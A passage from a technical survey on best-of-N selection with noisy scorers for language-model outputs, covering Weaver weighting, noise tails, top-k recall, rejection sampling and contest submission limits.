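Extra models helped in all six comparisons. Extra prompts helped in two and hurt in four. Averaging independent noise would not by itself make results worse, so some of the new prompts were probably worse than the original. The paper's text reports average gains of about one point from extra prompts, which doesn't match these figures. The result would also be hard to repeat without correctness labels, which are needed to identify the five best scorers.

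Scores also varied more between models than between calls in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, where the spread between three judges was two to four times the spread between ten runs of one judge. Some of that spread doesn't affect rankings. One judge's average on a metric was 0.075 higher than another's, and a constant difference like that doesn't change which response either judge prefers.

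### How Weaver weights its scorers

The formula for m scorers assumes that all are equally good. Adding a bad scorer reduces the average margin along with the noise, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a plain average of ten reward models from the top of a public leaderboard chose a correct solution for 69.1 percent of problems across four benchmarks, hardly better than the 68.4 percent of a single unranked solution. Their method, Weaver, gives better scorers more weight, and it estimates how good they are almost without labels:

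1. Rescale the scores of 33 reward models and judges to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Turn each score into a yes or no vote. The thresholds, and an estimate of how many solutions are correct, come from a labelled sample of about 1 percent of the problems.
3. Drop scorers whose rate of yes votes is implausible, such as those that accept nearly everything when few solutions are correct.
4. Estimate how often each remaining scorer accepts correct and wrong solutions, using the rates at which the scorers agree.
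5. Combine the votes into a probability of correctness for each solution, and pick the highest.

The fourth step looks impossible without labels, but it follows from an assumption that scorers err independently once we know whether the solution is correct. Let scorer i accept correct solutions with probability a_i and wrong ones with probability f_i, and let p be the share of solutions that are correct. Then the covariance between the votes of scorers i and j is

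$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_i, S_j) = p(1-p)(a_i - f_i)(a_j - f_j)$$

Two scorers agree more often than chance only because both respond to correctness, so their level of agreement measures how well they do so. With three or more scorers, the equations determine every difference a_i − f_i except for the overall sign. Weaver settles the sign by assuming that most scorers do better than chance, which is one reason for dropping bad scorers first. In practice, it fits the agreement rates for all pairs at once by gradient descent.

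The fifth step is Bayes' rule. If a scorer accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 50 percent of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 1.8. Acceptance by a scorer with rates of 80 and 10 percent multiplies them by 8, so it is much stronger evidence.

With 100 solutions per problem, Weaver chose a correct one 87.7 percent of the time on average, while majority voting did so 72.2 percent of the time and coverage was 91.9 percent. However, Iyengar found the released Weaver scores unreliable on GPQA. Running all the scorers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation.

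Shared errors undermine two of Weaver's steps. If several scorers accept the same wrong solutions, they agree more often, and the fourth step treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. The fifth step then counts the same evidence repeatedly. Five copies of the scorer with the factor of 1.8 would multiply the odds by about 19, although they provide no more information than one copy. Weighting can reduce the influence of a bad scorer, but it can't correct an error that all the scorers share. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that gains shrank as they added more scorers, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard examples.

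### Gumbel noise

The examples so far have used Gaussian noise, which very rarely produces large deviations. Gumbel noise has a longer upper tail. The chance that a Gumbel variable of scale β stays below t is exp(−e^{−t/β}), and its standard deviation is about 1.28β. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, use Gumbel noise to model an employer who sees a noisy ranking of job candidates. Adding Gumbel noise to true values and sorting gives a random ranking called the Plackett–Luce model. Much of their analysis concerns a "superstar" case, with one strong candidate and equally weak others, which corresponds to one correct solution whose N − 1 competitors all lie γ below it.

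Its top-1 recall has an exact formula. The highest of N − 1 independent Gumbel variables is below t with probability

$$\left(e^{-e^{-t/\beta}}\right)^{N-1} = e^{-e^{-(t - \beta\ln(N-1))/\beta}}$$

so it is again a Gumbel variable, moved up by β ln(N − 1). The correct solution therefore competes with a single rival at a distance of γ − β ln(N − 1). The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, which gives

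$$\Pr[\text{correct solution first}] = \frac{e^{\gamma/\beta}}{e^{\gamma/\beta} + N - 1}$$

The table compares this with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation σ for 100 solutions.

| Margin γ/σ | Top-1 recall, Gaussian | Top-1 recall, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 92% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | 86% |

For a miss rate of δ, the required margin is

$$\gamma = \beta \ln\frac{(N-1)(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

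With Gumbel noise, the required margin grows with the logarithm of N, whereas the sub-Gaussian bound grows only with the square root of that logarithm. At δ = 5 percent, going from 100 to 10,000 solutions raises the margin from 5.9σ to 9.5σ with Gumbel noise, and from 4.3σ to 5.6σ with Gaussian noise.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a rule that deliberately randomizes selection, picking each solution with probability proportional to e^{r/T}, where r is its reward and T is a temperature. This is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise of scale T to every reward and taking the highest. In the paper's mathematical model and in tests on GSM8K, some temperature worked best for a fixed number of samples. When the reward is wrong about which solution is best, always picking the highest-reward solution can be worse than sampling this way.

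### Noise that fills the top ranks

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a distribution heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed by this definition because its tail shrinks like 1/t³, but Gumbel noise is not, because its tail shrinks like e^{−t/β}.

Suppose a correct solution scores 4σ above 9,999 wrong ones before noise is added, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. With Gaussian noise, on average 0.3 wrong solutions have noise above 4σ, so the correct solution usually ranks first if its own noise is zero. With t-distributed noise of the same standard deviation, about 31 wrong solutions have noise above 4σ, and the tenth-highest has noise of about 5.9σ, so wrong solutions fill the top ten. In a pool of 100, the same t-distributed noise puts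 only 0.3 wrong solutions above 4σ on average.

Kwa and colleagues developed their theory in work on training language models with learned rewards, but part of it is about selection. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error, and study the average V among outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a much lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average V back to its value without selection, because an extremely high reward is then almost always the result of a huge error. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

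Correctness has only two values, which makes the argument simpler. Measure scores from the latent quality of the wrong solutions, and let F̄(t) be the chance that the noise is at least t. A score of at least t then multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by

$$\frac{\bar F(t-\gamma)}{\bar F(t)}$$

For γ = 4σ and a score of at least 6σ, the factor is about 23 million with Gaussian noise, 165 with Gumbel noise and 21 with the t-distribution. As the threshold rises, the Gaussian factor grows without limit and the Gumbel factor levels off at e^{γ/β}, or 169. The t-distribution's factor falls back towards 1 and is about 2 for a score of at least 20σ, so with heavy-tailed noise an extremely high score is weaker evidence than a moderately high one.

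Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models for chat responses. They scored 30,000 random strings with one model, and random strings plus 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model with the other. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The results mostly suggested light tails, though those for one set of random strings were ambiguous. This is mild reassurance about ORMs, which they did not test. Iyengar found that the tail can matter even for small pools. In forecasts of best-of-N accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, with at most 16 attempts per task, the forecast was 5 points too high with the observed tail of the scores and 7 points too low with a Gaussian tail.

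Heavy-tailed noise can still affect a reranker whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Such scores can't literally be heavy-tailed, but mapping unbounded scores into this range with an increasing function preserves their order, so any solution that a huge error put at the top stays there.

Light tails don't guarantee success either if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which only outputs of middling quality have noisy rewards. The noise is Gaussian and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest rewards go to middling outputs. Noisier scores can likewise lift wrong solutions above a correct one, even if the correct one has a margin of 3 over 99 wrong ones. If all the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the correct solution ranks first 68 percent of the time. If the wrong solutions' noise has a standard deviation of 2, that falls to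 6 percent. Making the correct solution's noise equally large raises it to 18 percent, because the correct solution can then also get a very high score by chance.

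## What happens to the top of the ranking as more solutions are sampled

The bound on the miss rate contains the factor N − 1, so it rises with every extra sample. This is because the bound considers only one correct solution, while the number of wrong ones grows. People still expect better results from sampling more because some of the extra solutions are also correct. A model that solves a problem one time in ten adds, on average, one correct solution with every ten samples.

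The table gives top-1 recall in both situations. Scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and correct solutions score 2σ higher on average than incorrect ones, close to the gap implied by the median AUC on LiveCodeBench.

| Samples N | Exactly one correct solution in the pool | Each solution correct with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 50% |
| 100 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 99% |
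| 10,000 | 4% | 99.8% |

At N = 10, the right-hand column is lower only because 35 percent of those pools contain no correct solution. As N increases beyond 10, the columns move in opposite directions.

Results for hard problems resemble the left-hand column until the number of samples is very large. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, it would need tens of millions of samples before the top-ranked solution was as likely to be right as wrong.

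### The exact formula for best-of-N

Iyengar proves a formula for the right-hand column that holds for any score distribution without ties. Let G_c be the distribution of a correct solution's score and G_w that of a wrong one's, with densities g_c and g_w. A random solution's score then has the distribution

$$H(y) = p\,G_c(y) + (1-p)\,G_w(y)$$

A solution with score y ranks first if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability H(y)^(N−1). Any of the N solutions could be the winner, and each is correct with probability p. The probability that the winner is correct is therefore

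$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G_c}\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right]$$

To see where this goes as N grows, it helps to define the precision at a single score, meaning the share of solutions with score y that are correct:

$$\eta(y) = \frac{p\,g_c(y)}{p\,g_c(y) + (1-p)\,g_w(y)}$$

P_N is the average of η over the distribution of the winning score. As N grows, the winning score approaches the top of the score range, so P_N tends to the limit of η there, which we call the top precision, L. L does not depend on how well the scorer separates ordinary solutions.

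Sampling more solutions never lowers P_N if η never falls as the score rises, which is the monotonicity that Dughmi and colleagues assume. This is because a larger pool can't lower the winning score.

### The same calculation for a shortlist

A shortlist of k solutions misses when all k are wrong. Suppose the lowest-scoring of them has score y. It has to be wrong, the k − 1 solutions above it have to be wrong too, and the remaining N − k can be anything that scores below y. There are N ways to choose the lowest member and C(N−1, k−1) ways to choose the ones above it, and the product of these is k·C(N, k). Hence

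$$\Pr[\text{miss}] = k\binom{N}{k}\int (1-p)\,g_w(y)\,\big[(1-p)(1-G_w(y))\big]^{k-1} H(y)^{N-k}\,dy$$

For k = 1, the integral is 1 − P_N. If correct and wrong solutions have the same score distribution, the integral is (1 − p)^k and recall equals pass@k. If every correct solution outscores every wrong one, the integral is (1 − p)^N and recall equals coverage. Given their scores, the solutions are correct or wrong independently of each other, so the miss rate tends to (1 − L)^k as N grows.

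### Two scorers with the same AUC

This example again uses p = 0.1 and compares two scorers that both have an AUC of 0.92. With the first, the scores of correct and wrong solutions each have a standard deviation of 1 and the means are 2 apart, as before. With the second, the scores of wrong solutions have a standard deviation of 2, those of correct solutions still have a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 3.16 apart.

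| Samples N | Equal spread, top-1 | Wrong solutions more spread out, top-1 | Wrong solutions more spread out, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 42% | 65% |
| 100 | 92% | 42% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 17% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 3% | 74% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | below 1% | 12% |

With equal spread, a score of y multiplies the odds of correctness by e^{2y−2}, which grows without limit, so L = 1. With unequal spread, the density of correct scores shrinks like e^{−y²/2}, faster than the density of wrong scores, which shrinks like e^{−y²/8}, so nearly every solution with a high enough score is wrong and L = 0. This scorer's top-1 recall peaks at about 48 percent near N = 30, and by 10,000 samples it is below the 10 percent expected from picking a solution at random.

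At 1,000 samples, top-1 recall has dropped to 17 percent, but the shortlist of ten still has a recall of 99 percent. By 100,000 samples, the shortlist's recall too is far below the 65 percent that a random shortlist achieves. As before, a scorer whose scores are noisier for wrong solutions than for correct ones is enough to cause this, even without heavy tails. Such a scorer seems quite possible, since there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

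### Scorers that level off in between

L can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. *Majority of the Bests* expresses it through c, the limit of the ratio between the chance that a correct solution scores above y and the chance that a wrong one does:

$$L = \frac{c\,p}{1 - p + c\,p}$$

The paper's true-or-false example adds exponential noise with mean β to the oracle reward, which gives c = e^{1/β}. With β = 0.5 and p = 0.1, best-of-N accuracy levels off at 45 percent.

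A scorer that only answers yes or no levels off even sooner. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, study robots that propose several actions and let a learned verifier choose one. If the verifier judges every action correctly with probability v, and the system picks at random among the approved actions, then the success rate tends to

$$\frac{p\,v}{p\,v + (1-p)(1-v)}$$

When each proposal has a 90 percent chance of being correct and the verifier judges each proposal correctly 90 percent of the time, sampling a second proposal raises the success rate from 90 to 97 percent. Sampling more proposals can raise it to at most 98.8 percent. With the same verifier but a 10 percent chance that each proposal is correct, the limit is only 50 percent.

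Accuracy levels off in real pools too. On one MMLU-Pro maths question, Qwen2.5-3B was right 30 percent of the time, and best-of-N with the ArmoRM reward model stayed below 80 percent even at large N. *Majority of the Bests* estimates that best-of-64 had a success probability between 0.1 and 0.9 on about 175 of 500 such questions, so the answer it returned on those depended partly on luck. The limit also depends on the kind of problem. Iyengar took the solution with the highest Weaver score from pools of 4 to 64 and found it correct for 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems but only about 43 percent of GPQA questions. On GPQA, choosing an answer approved by a single judge call did better, at 46 to 49 percent.

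### When quality is a matter of degree

Correctness is all or nothing, but some tasks care about average quality, such as how fast a program runs. Li and colleagues extend their analysis to continuous rewards. The Gaussian case is short enough to work out here. Let quality have standard deviation σ_G across the generator's solutions and let the scorer add independent noise with standard deviation σ_V. The winner's score is then about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average, and a fraction σ_G²/(σ_G² + σ_V²) of any excess in the score is real quality. The expected gain over a single sample is therefore approximately

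$$\sqrt{2\ln N}\;\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_V^2}}$$

The approximation √(2 ln N) is somewhat high at practical N. For 100 standard normal draws it gives 3.0, while the expected maximum is 2.5. With σ_G = σ_V = 1, the gain is about 1.8 for 100 samples and 2.7 for 10,000, compared with 2.5 and 3.9 for a perfect scorer. The noisy scorer's gain is the same fraction of the perfect scorer's at every N. That fraction equals the correlation between score and quality, about 71 percent here. More samples never reduce the gain in this model, because the noise has the same spread at every level of quality.

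### Reading the future off the ROC curve

Dorner and colleagues reach the same results through the ROC curve. Write T(F) for the share of correct solutions that score above a threshold when a share F of the wrong ones do. Their formula for best-of-N is

$$P_N = 1 - (1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF, \qquad \psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F))$$

Here ψ(F) is the share of all solutions below the threshold, which is H(y) written in terms of the false-positive rate instead of the score. This change of variable removes the score scale and leaves only p and the curve.

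When N is large, ψ^(N−1) is close to zero except where F is tiny, so only the bottom-left corner of the curve counts. If the curve starts at the origin with slope T′(0), the limit is

$$L = \frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + 1 - p}$$

If the curve instead starts above the origin, some correct solutions outscore every wrong one and the limit is 1. The slope at the origin is the ratio g_c/g_w at the top of the score range, so it is another way to express the top precision. The second scorer in the table has a slope of zero there, even though its AUC is 0.92.

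Sampling more solutions can't lower accuracy on a problem whose ROC curve is concave. So if average accuracy falls as more are sampled, and the fall isn't due to chance, the curve isn't concave on at least some of the problems.

### Stopping early instead of sampling N

Best-of-N always pays for N solutions, even if the first one gets an excellent score. Rejection sampling draws solutions one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. Its accuracy is the precision at that threshold, the same quantity that limited Iyengar's voting system. If a share T of correct solutions and a share F of wrong ones pass, the average number of samples is

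$$\frac{1}{p\,T + (1-p)F}$$

Suppose each sampled solution is correct with probability p = 0.3, and a yes/no scorer accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones. Rejection sampling returns a correct solution 79 percent of the time and uses 2.9 samples on average. Best-of-3 returns a correct solution only 58 percent of the time, mostly because 29 percent of its pools contain no accepted solution, so it has to return a rejected one.

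Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Both methods approach the same accuracy as computation increases, so the advantage eventually disappears. Their experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500 matched this. With small Qwen3 models writing and scoring the solutions and a cap of 25 samples, rejection sampling was more accurate at first, and then best-of-N caught up.

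Iyengar seems to find the opposite on SWE-bench Verified, where picking the highest score beat every acceptance threshold he tried from two attempts upward. But he applied the thresholds to a fixed number of attempts and chose randomly among the accepted ones, so they saved no computation. In a simulation based on real CodeContests data, he let the system stop at the first accepted program, and it matched the fixed plan's success while using 5 to 25 percent less of the budget. Best-of-N still has the practical advantage that all N solutions can run in parallel and the amount of computation is known beforehand.

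### Small pools don't predict large ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that a scorer's accuracy on pools of ten can't, in general, be extrapolated to pools of a thousand. For any scorer whose best-of-N accuracy has a limit below 1, and any pool size n, there are two other scorers whose accuracy is nearly identical to the original's for every N up to n. As N grows further, the accuracy of one eventually goes to 0 and that of the other to 1.

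Suppose two scorers differ only on a class of wrong solutions that makes up one in a million samples, and the second scorer gives that class the highest score of all. The difference affects only about one in 10,000 pools of 100 solutions, but in pools of ten million, the second scorer almost always ranks a wrong solution first. Assuming a concave ROC curve rules out the collapse but not the climb to 1, so results from small pools still give no useful upper limit for large ones.

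In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, different scorers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy on one GSM8K question up to N = 3, then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter scorer matched a 32-billion-parameter one with few samples but fell behind with more. The close fit between predicted and measured curves on single questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ROC curves used for the predictions were estimated from the same 1,000 responses that were resampled to measure accuracy.

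The theorem covers the worst case, and a curve fit may do well over a short range. Iyengar's SWE-bench forecasts started from pilots of up to six attempts. A fitted power law was off by 1.6 points on average, and the estimator built on the exact formula was off by 3.3. The exact formula takes the tail of the score distribution as an input, and a small pilot contains very little of that tail.

### The worst case for a given average error

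People usually report how accurate a scorer is on average, so it's natural to ask what average accuracy guarantees. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this for any reward, binary or not. Let r* be the true reward, r the scorer's estimate, and ε the root-mean-square error over the generator's own solutions:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - r^{*}(x,y))^2\right]$$

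Regret here is the expected true reward of some better way of answering minus that of best-of-N. If the true reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and best-of-N is compared with always answering correctly, regret equals the miss rate for k = 1.

Part of the regret comes from not having sampled a good solution, and it shrinks as N grows. The other part is of order

$$\sqrt{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

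and comes from the scorer. A short argument explains it. Best-of-N returns any given solution with at most N times the probability that the generator has of writing it. The mean squared error on the returned solution is therefore at most Nε², and the average size of the error is at most the square root of that.

In the worst case, all of the scorer's error falls on solutions that best-of-N is likely to find. With ε = 0.05 and N = 100, the scorer could rate 99 in 100 solutions perfectly and overrate the remaining one by 0.5. Its average error would still be small, but a pool of 100 would contain at least one overrated solution 63 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N loses this much, up to logarithmic factors.

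Best-of-N's only setting is N, which must be large enough to find good solutions but small enough to avoid overrated ones. With the best N, its worst-case regret is of order ε^{2/3}, while the best possible method achieves order ε. For plain correctness, where the comparison is with a random correct solution, a stronger theorem in the same paper shows that best-of-N also achieves order ε, up to a logarithmic factor, with N of order (1/p) ln(1/ε). At p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that would be about 46 samples, ignoring constants.

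Huang and colleagues also propose a method whose guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. It rejects any sampled solution that scores below a cut-off and accepts the others with a probability that rises in proportion to their score above it. A second setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores, and limits how much more likely the method can make any solution than it was under the generator. Because of this limit, extra samples can't concentrate the choice on a few overrated solutions.

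Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that expected reward is often the wrong measure. They use win-rate, which is based on pairwise comparisons like those used to train and evaluate reward models. Under this measure, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen, while the earlier alternatives are suboptimal. Best-of-N can still get worse when N is too large, so they add a variant that avoids this problem.

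These worst cases are consistent with the equal-spread scorer's recall climbing to nearly 100 percent. Mean squared error does not measure where in the ranking the errors fall, and few of that scorer's errors fall at the top.

### Early evidence of a decline

Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline beyond about 400 samples, so by the ROC argument their scorer must have ranked some wrong solutions above the correct ones on at least some problems.

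In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that false positives limit how much resampling can improve accuracy, and that the best number of attempts is often small. More attempts raise the chance of submitting a wrong program, even though they can't lower the chance of submitting a correct one if the system submits the first program that passes the tests.

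If tests accept every correct program and 1 percent of wrong ones, then on a problem that the model solves half the time, 99 percent of accepted programs are correct, and the first few samples usually include one. On a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, only 9 percent of accepted programs are correct, and the system accepts at least one program within 100 samples 67 percent of the time. Late acceptances come mostly from hard problems, so if a wrong submission does more harm than no submission, it is better to stop sampling early.

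Iyengar measured how often a model's wrong programs pass the original HumanEval tests, using a stricter test suite to decide which programs were wrong. The rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Similarly, for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. After he adjusted the threshold so that both models' correct answers passed equally often, this held for only 9 of the 19. The stronger model's answers, both correct and wrong, had higher scores. This doesn't affect a ranking of one model's solutions but could distort a ranking that mixes solutions from both.

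### Voting among the winners

If best-of-N returns the right answer 60 percent of the time and spreads the other 40 percent over several wrong answers, then running it many times and taking the most common result would almost always be right. Repeated runs would cost too many samples, so *Majority of the Bests* simulates them from a single pool:

1. Sample N solutions and score them once.
2. Draw a subset of m solutions from the pool, with replacement, and note the final answer of the highest-scored one.
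3. Repeat this many times and return the answer that wins most often.

The solution in position j from the bottom of the ranking wins a subset with probability (j/N)^m − ((j−1)/N)^m, so there's no need to run the simulation. In the cable-package problem, with N = 5 and m = 2, solution A wins 36 percent of the subsets, B 28, D 20, C 12 and E 4. B and D both answer 34 dollars and together win 48 percent, so the method returns the correct answer even though A has the highest score.

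The subsets have to be much smaller than the pool. With m = N, the top solution appears in at least 63 percent of the subsets and wins each of them, so the vote selects the same solution as best-of-N. The paper uses either m = √N or a rule that sets m automatically.

The experiments covered five benchmarks, three generators and two general-purpose reward models, with 500 questions per benchmark and N = 128. The automatic version beat best-of-N in 23 of the 30 combinations and tied in two. It lost in five, all on GSM8K or a commonsense quiz, by less than a point each time. The largest gain was on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, where accuracy rose from 51.6 to 62.9 percent.

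Most of that gain is possible without the new method. Plain majority voting scored 60.7 percent on the same pools, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores matched the new method's 62.9. With Qwen2.5-3B and the other reward model, the new method has a clearer advantage. It scored 70.0 percent, compared with 64.0 for best-of-N, 66.4 for majority voting and 67.5 for the weighted vote.

The method makes best-of-N's more likely outcome, success or failure, even more likely. In the two-answer example with exponential noise, its probability of success approaches 1 if L is above one half and 0 if L is below. Like majority voting, it can't choose among programs or proofs that all differ.

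### Penalising unfamiliar solutions

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, start from the idea that a scorer is most likely to be wrong about solutions unlike those it learned from. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. On an unusual response the prediction is poor, so its squared error α(x, y) can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. Selection then uses the penalised score

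$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this caution, since reinforcement learning uses the same kind of prediction error in the opposite way, to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar states.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 responses per problem, and OASST, an open reward model for chat, scored them. The small network was trained only on responses to GSM8K training problems. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

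| Ranked by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, at N = 512 and with the same penalty weight, predicting the reward model's activations gave 81.0 percent, and predicting those of a random network gave 74.9 percent.

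On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best (bottom row), so this reward model made selection worse there even with the penalty. A scorer trained on correctness labels might have shown a smaller decline, leaving less for the penalty to correct.

Familiarity may also be a poor sign of correctness on the problems where sampling hundreds of solutions matters most. If the generator nearly always fails on a problem, its typical solution is wrong, and the rare correct one may score lower because it looks unusual.

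## What a longer shortlist recovers

A longer shortlist helps only if someone or something can then pick out the correct solution in it. The selector may be a contest's official grader, an oracle check that is impractical to run on all N solutions, or a mathematician who will read three proofs but not a hundred.

The table gives the recall the Gaussian model predicts for 100 solutions, one of which is correct. The margin of 0.95 matches the AUC Iyengar measured on software repair, and a margin of 2 is close to the median for contest programs.

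| Places k | Random shortlist | Margin γ/σ = 0.95 | Margin γ/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 5% | 24% | 62% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 75% |
| 20 | 20% | 54% | 87% |
| 50 | 50% | 83% | 98% |

The first few places add the most. At a margin of 2, going from one place to five adds 30 points, while going from 20 to 50 adds 11. Later places are still much better than random picks. If the top ten have all failed the check, the eleventh solution is correct about 7 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for a random pick from the remaining 90. Checking it makes sense if a solved problem is worth more than about 14 checks.

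### A shortlist of ten from GPT-4o-mini

Wang and colleagues use k = 10 to illustrate their top-k bound and as the shortlist length in one of their experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to MATH problems and then scored them itself from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the ten highest-scored solutions and counted a problem as solved if any of them had the right answer. They found that varying the prompt, for instance by giving the model different roles, still helps when a model does the ranking.

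This is weak evidence about the bound. Wang and colleagues did not measure a margin or a noise scale, so nobody can calculate what the bound predicts for these pools. Even a high success rate wouldn't show that the bound holds, because ten random solutions to a MATH problem often include a correct one.

The scoring method also fits the theorem badly. The model scores every candidate from a single prompt that lists them all, so one solution's score can depend on the others. That may break the independence that the proof relies on. Ties are also likely. If the model gives only whole-number scores, 100 candidates share eleven possible scores, and when more than ten of them get the top score, something other than the score decides which ones make the list.

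For code, the team instead had GPT-4o-mini write ten unit tests for each problem and counted a program as correct if it passed at least one. Many wrong programs can pass one test, so this half of the experiment doesn't measure top-10 recall.

### Submission limits in programming contests

Programming contests give better evidence, because the organisers fix k and their grader is the oracle check. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early DeepMind system that submitted at most ten programs per problem, however many it sampled. It first ran the example tests from the problem statement, which removed about 99 percent of the programs. On roughly one problem in ten no program passed, and on many others tens of thousands did. AlphaCode then grouped the surviving programs by behaviour and submitted one from each group.

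*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points at the 2024 informatics olympiad, with 50 submissions per problem. Fifty random submissions would have averaged 156 points, and submitting all 10,000 solutions would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold. On the earlier recovery scale, where random submission is zero, the selection method recovered 28 percent of the available gap. The comparison works the same way here, although it uses points, which include partial credit for subtasks, instead of probabilities.

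A later OpenAI model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems under the same limit. The team sampled 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. They don't report a score for 50 random o3 solutions, so this selection may have raised the score a lot or not at all.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* makes that comparison for the 2025 problems. Nvidia's system, GenCluster, sampled 5,000 solutions per subtask from the open model gpt-oss-120b and grouped those that gave identical outputs on 100 machine-written test inputs. One solution from each group then went through ten one-on-one comparisons with solutions from other groups, and a language model picked the winner of each. The table gives the points for several ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from these solutions.

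| Order of submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Random solutions | 300 |
| Solutions with the longest reasoning first | 277 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Groups whose outputs agree most with the other solutions' | 314 |
| Groups with the most wins | 447 |

Selection added 147 points here, much more than the 57 in 2024, although the models, problems and scoring methods all differ. Nearly all of the gain came from the matches. Grouping alone did no better than random submission. Ordering by length of reasoning did worse than random, which is a reason to be careful about o3's result. GenCluster's score rose from 332 points with 50 solutions per subtask to 447 with 5,000, but the gap between its score and the score with unlimited submissions also widened.

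Contestants at the olympiad also learn the verdict on each submission before choosing the next. o1-ioi lowered a group's score each time it submitted a program from that group. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it also discarded programs for harder subtasks that disagreed with the accepted program on the easy inputs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses verdicts to write new solutions. Its model generates up to 2,000 candidates per subtask, in up to 50 rounds of 40, with the verdicts from earlier rounds in the prompt. It scored 439 points on the 2025 problems, enough for a gold medal. The top-k bound doesn't apply to such a system, because its candidate pool changes after every failure.

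The same model attempted the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. It generated up to 1,000 solutions per problem, and the researchers did some filtering before submitting them for official evaluation. It solved 10 of the 12 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions.

### Ten solutions or ten answers

Suppose a language model generates 100 solutions to the cable-package problem. Twelve of them repeat solution A's misreading of the bundle, arrive at 42 dollars, and score between 0.98 and 0.999. Thirty are correct, and the best of these scores 0.97. The top ten solutions therefore all give the answer 42 dollars. Nine of the ten places are wasted, because checking that answer once is enough to reject all ten solutions.

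A list of distinct answers avoids this. If each answer takes the score of its best solution, the list starts with 42 and 34, so two places are enough to include the correct answer. A list of k distinct answers never does worse than a list of k solutions, because if a correct solution is in the top k, fewer than k wrong solutions outrank it, and so fewer than k wrong answers can rank above the correct one.

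This also removes much of the damage from errors that many wrong solutions share, because the list counts each wrong answer only once.

Grouping numerical answers takes almost no work. Two correct programs rarely look alike, so the contest systems group programs by their behaviour on test inputs. If the inputs are too easy, a wrong program may match the correct ones on all 100 and then represent their group in the submission. GenCluster can recover because it returns to a group for another solution after going through the other groups.

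Distinct answers also make lucky guesses more likely, since four of them always cover a four-option question.

### Dropping rare answers before ranking

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, combine the scorer with the frequency of each answer. Their method has four steps:

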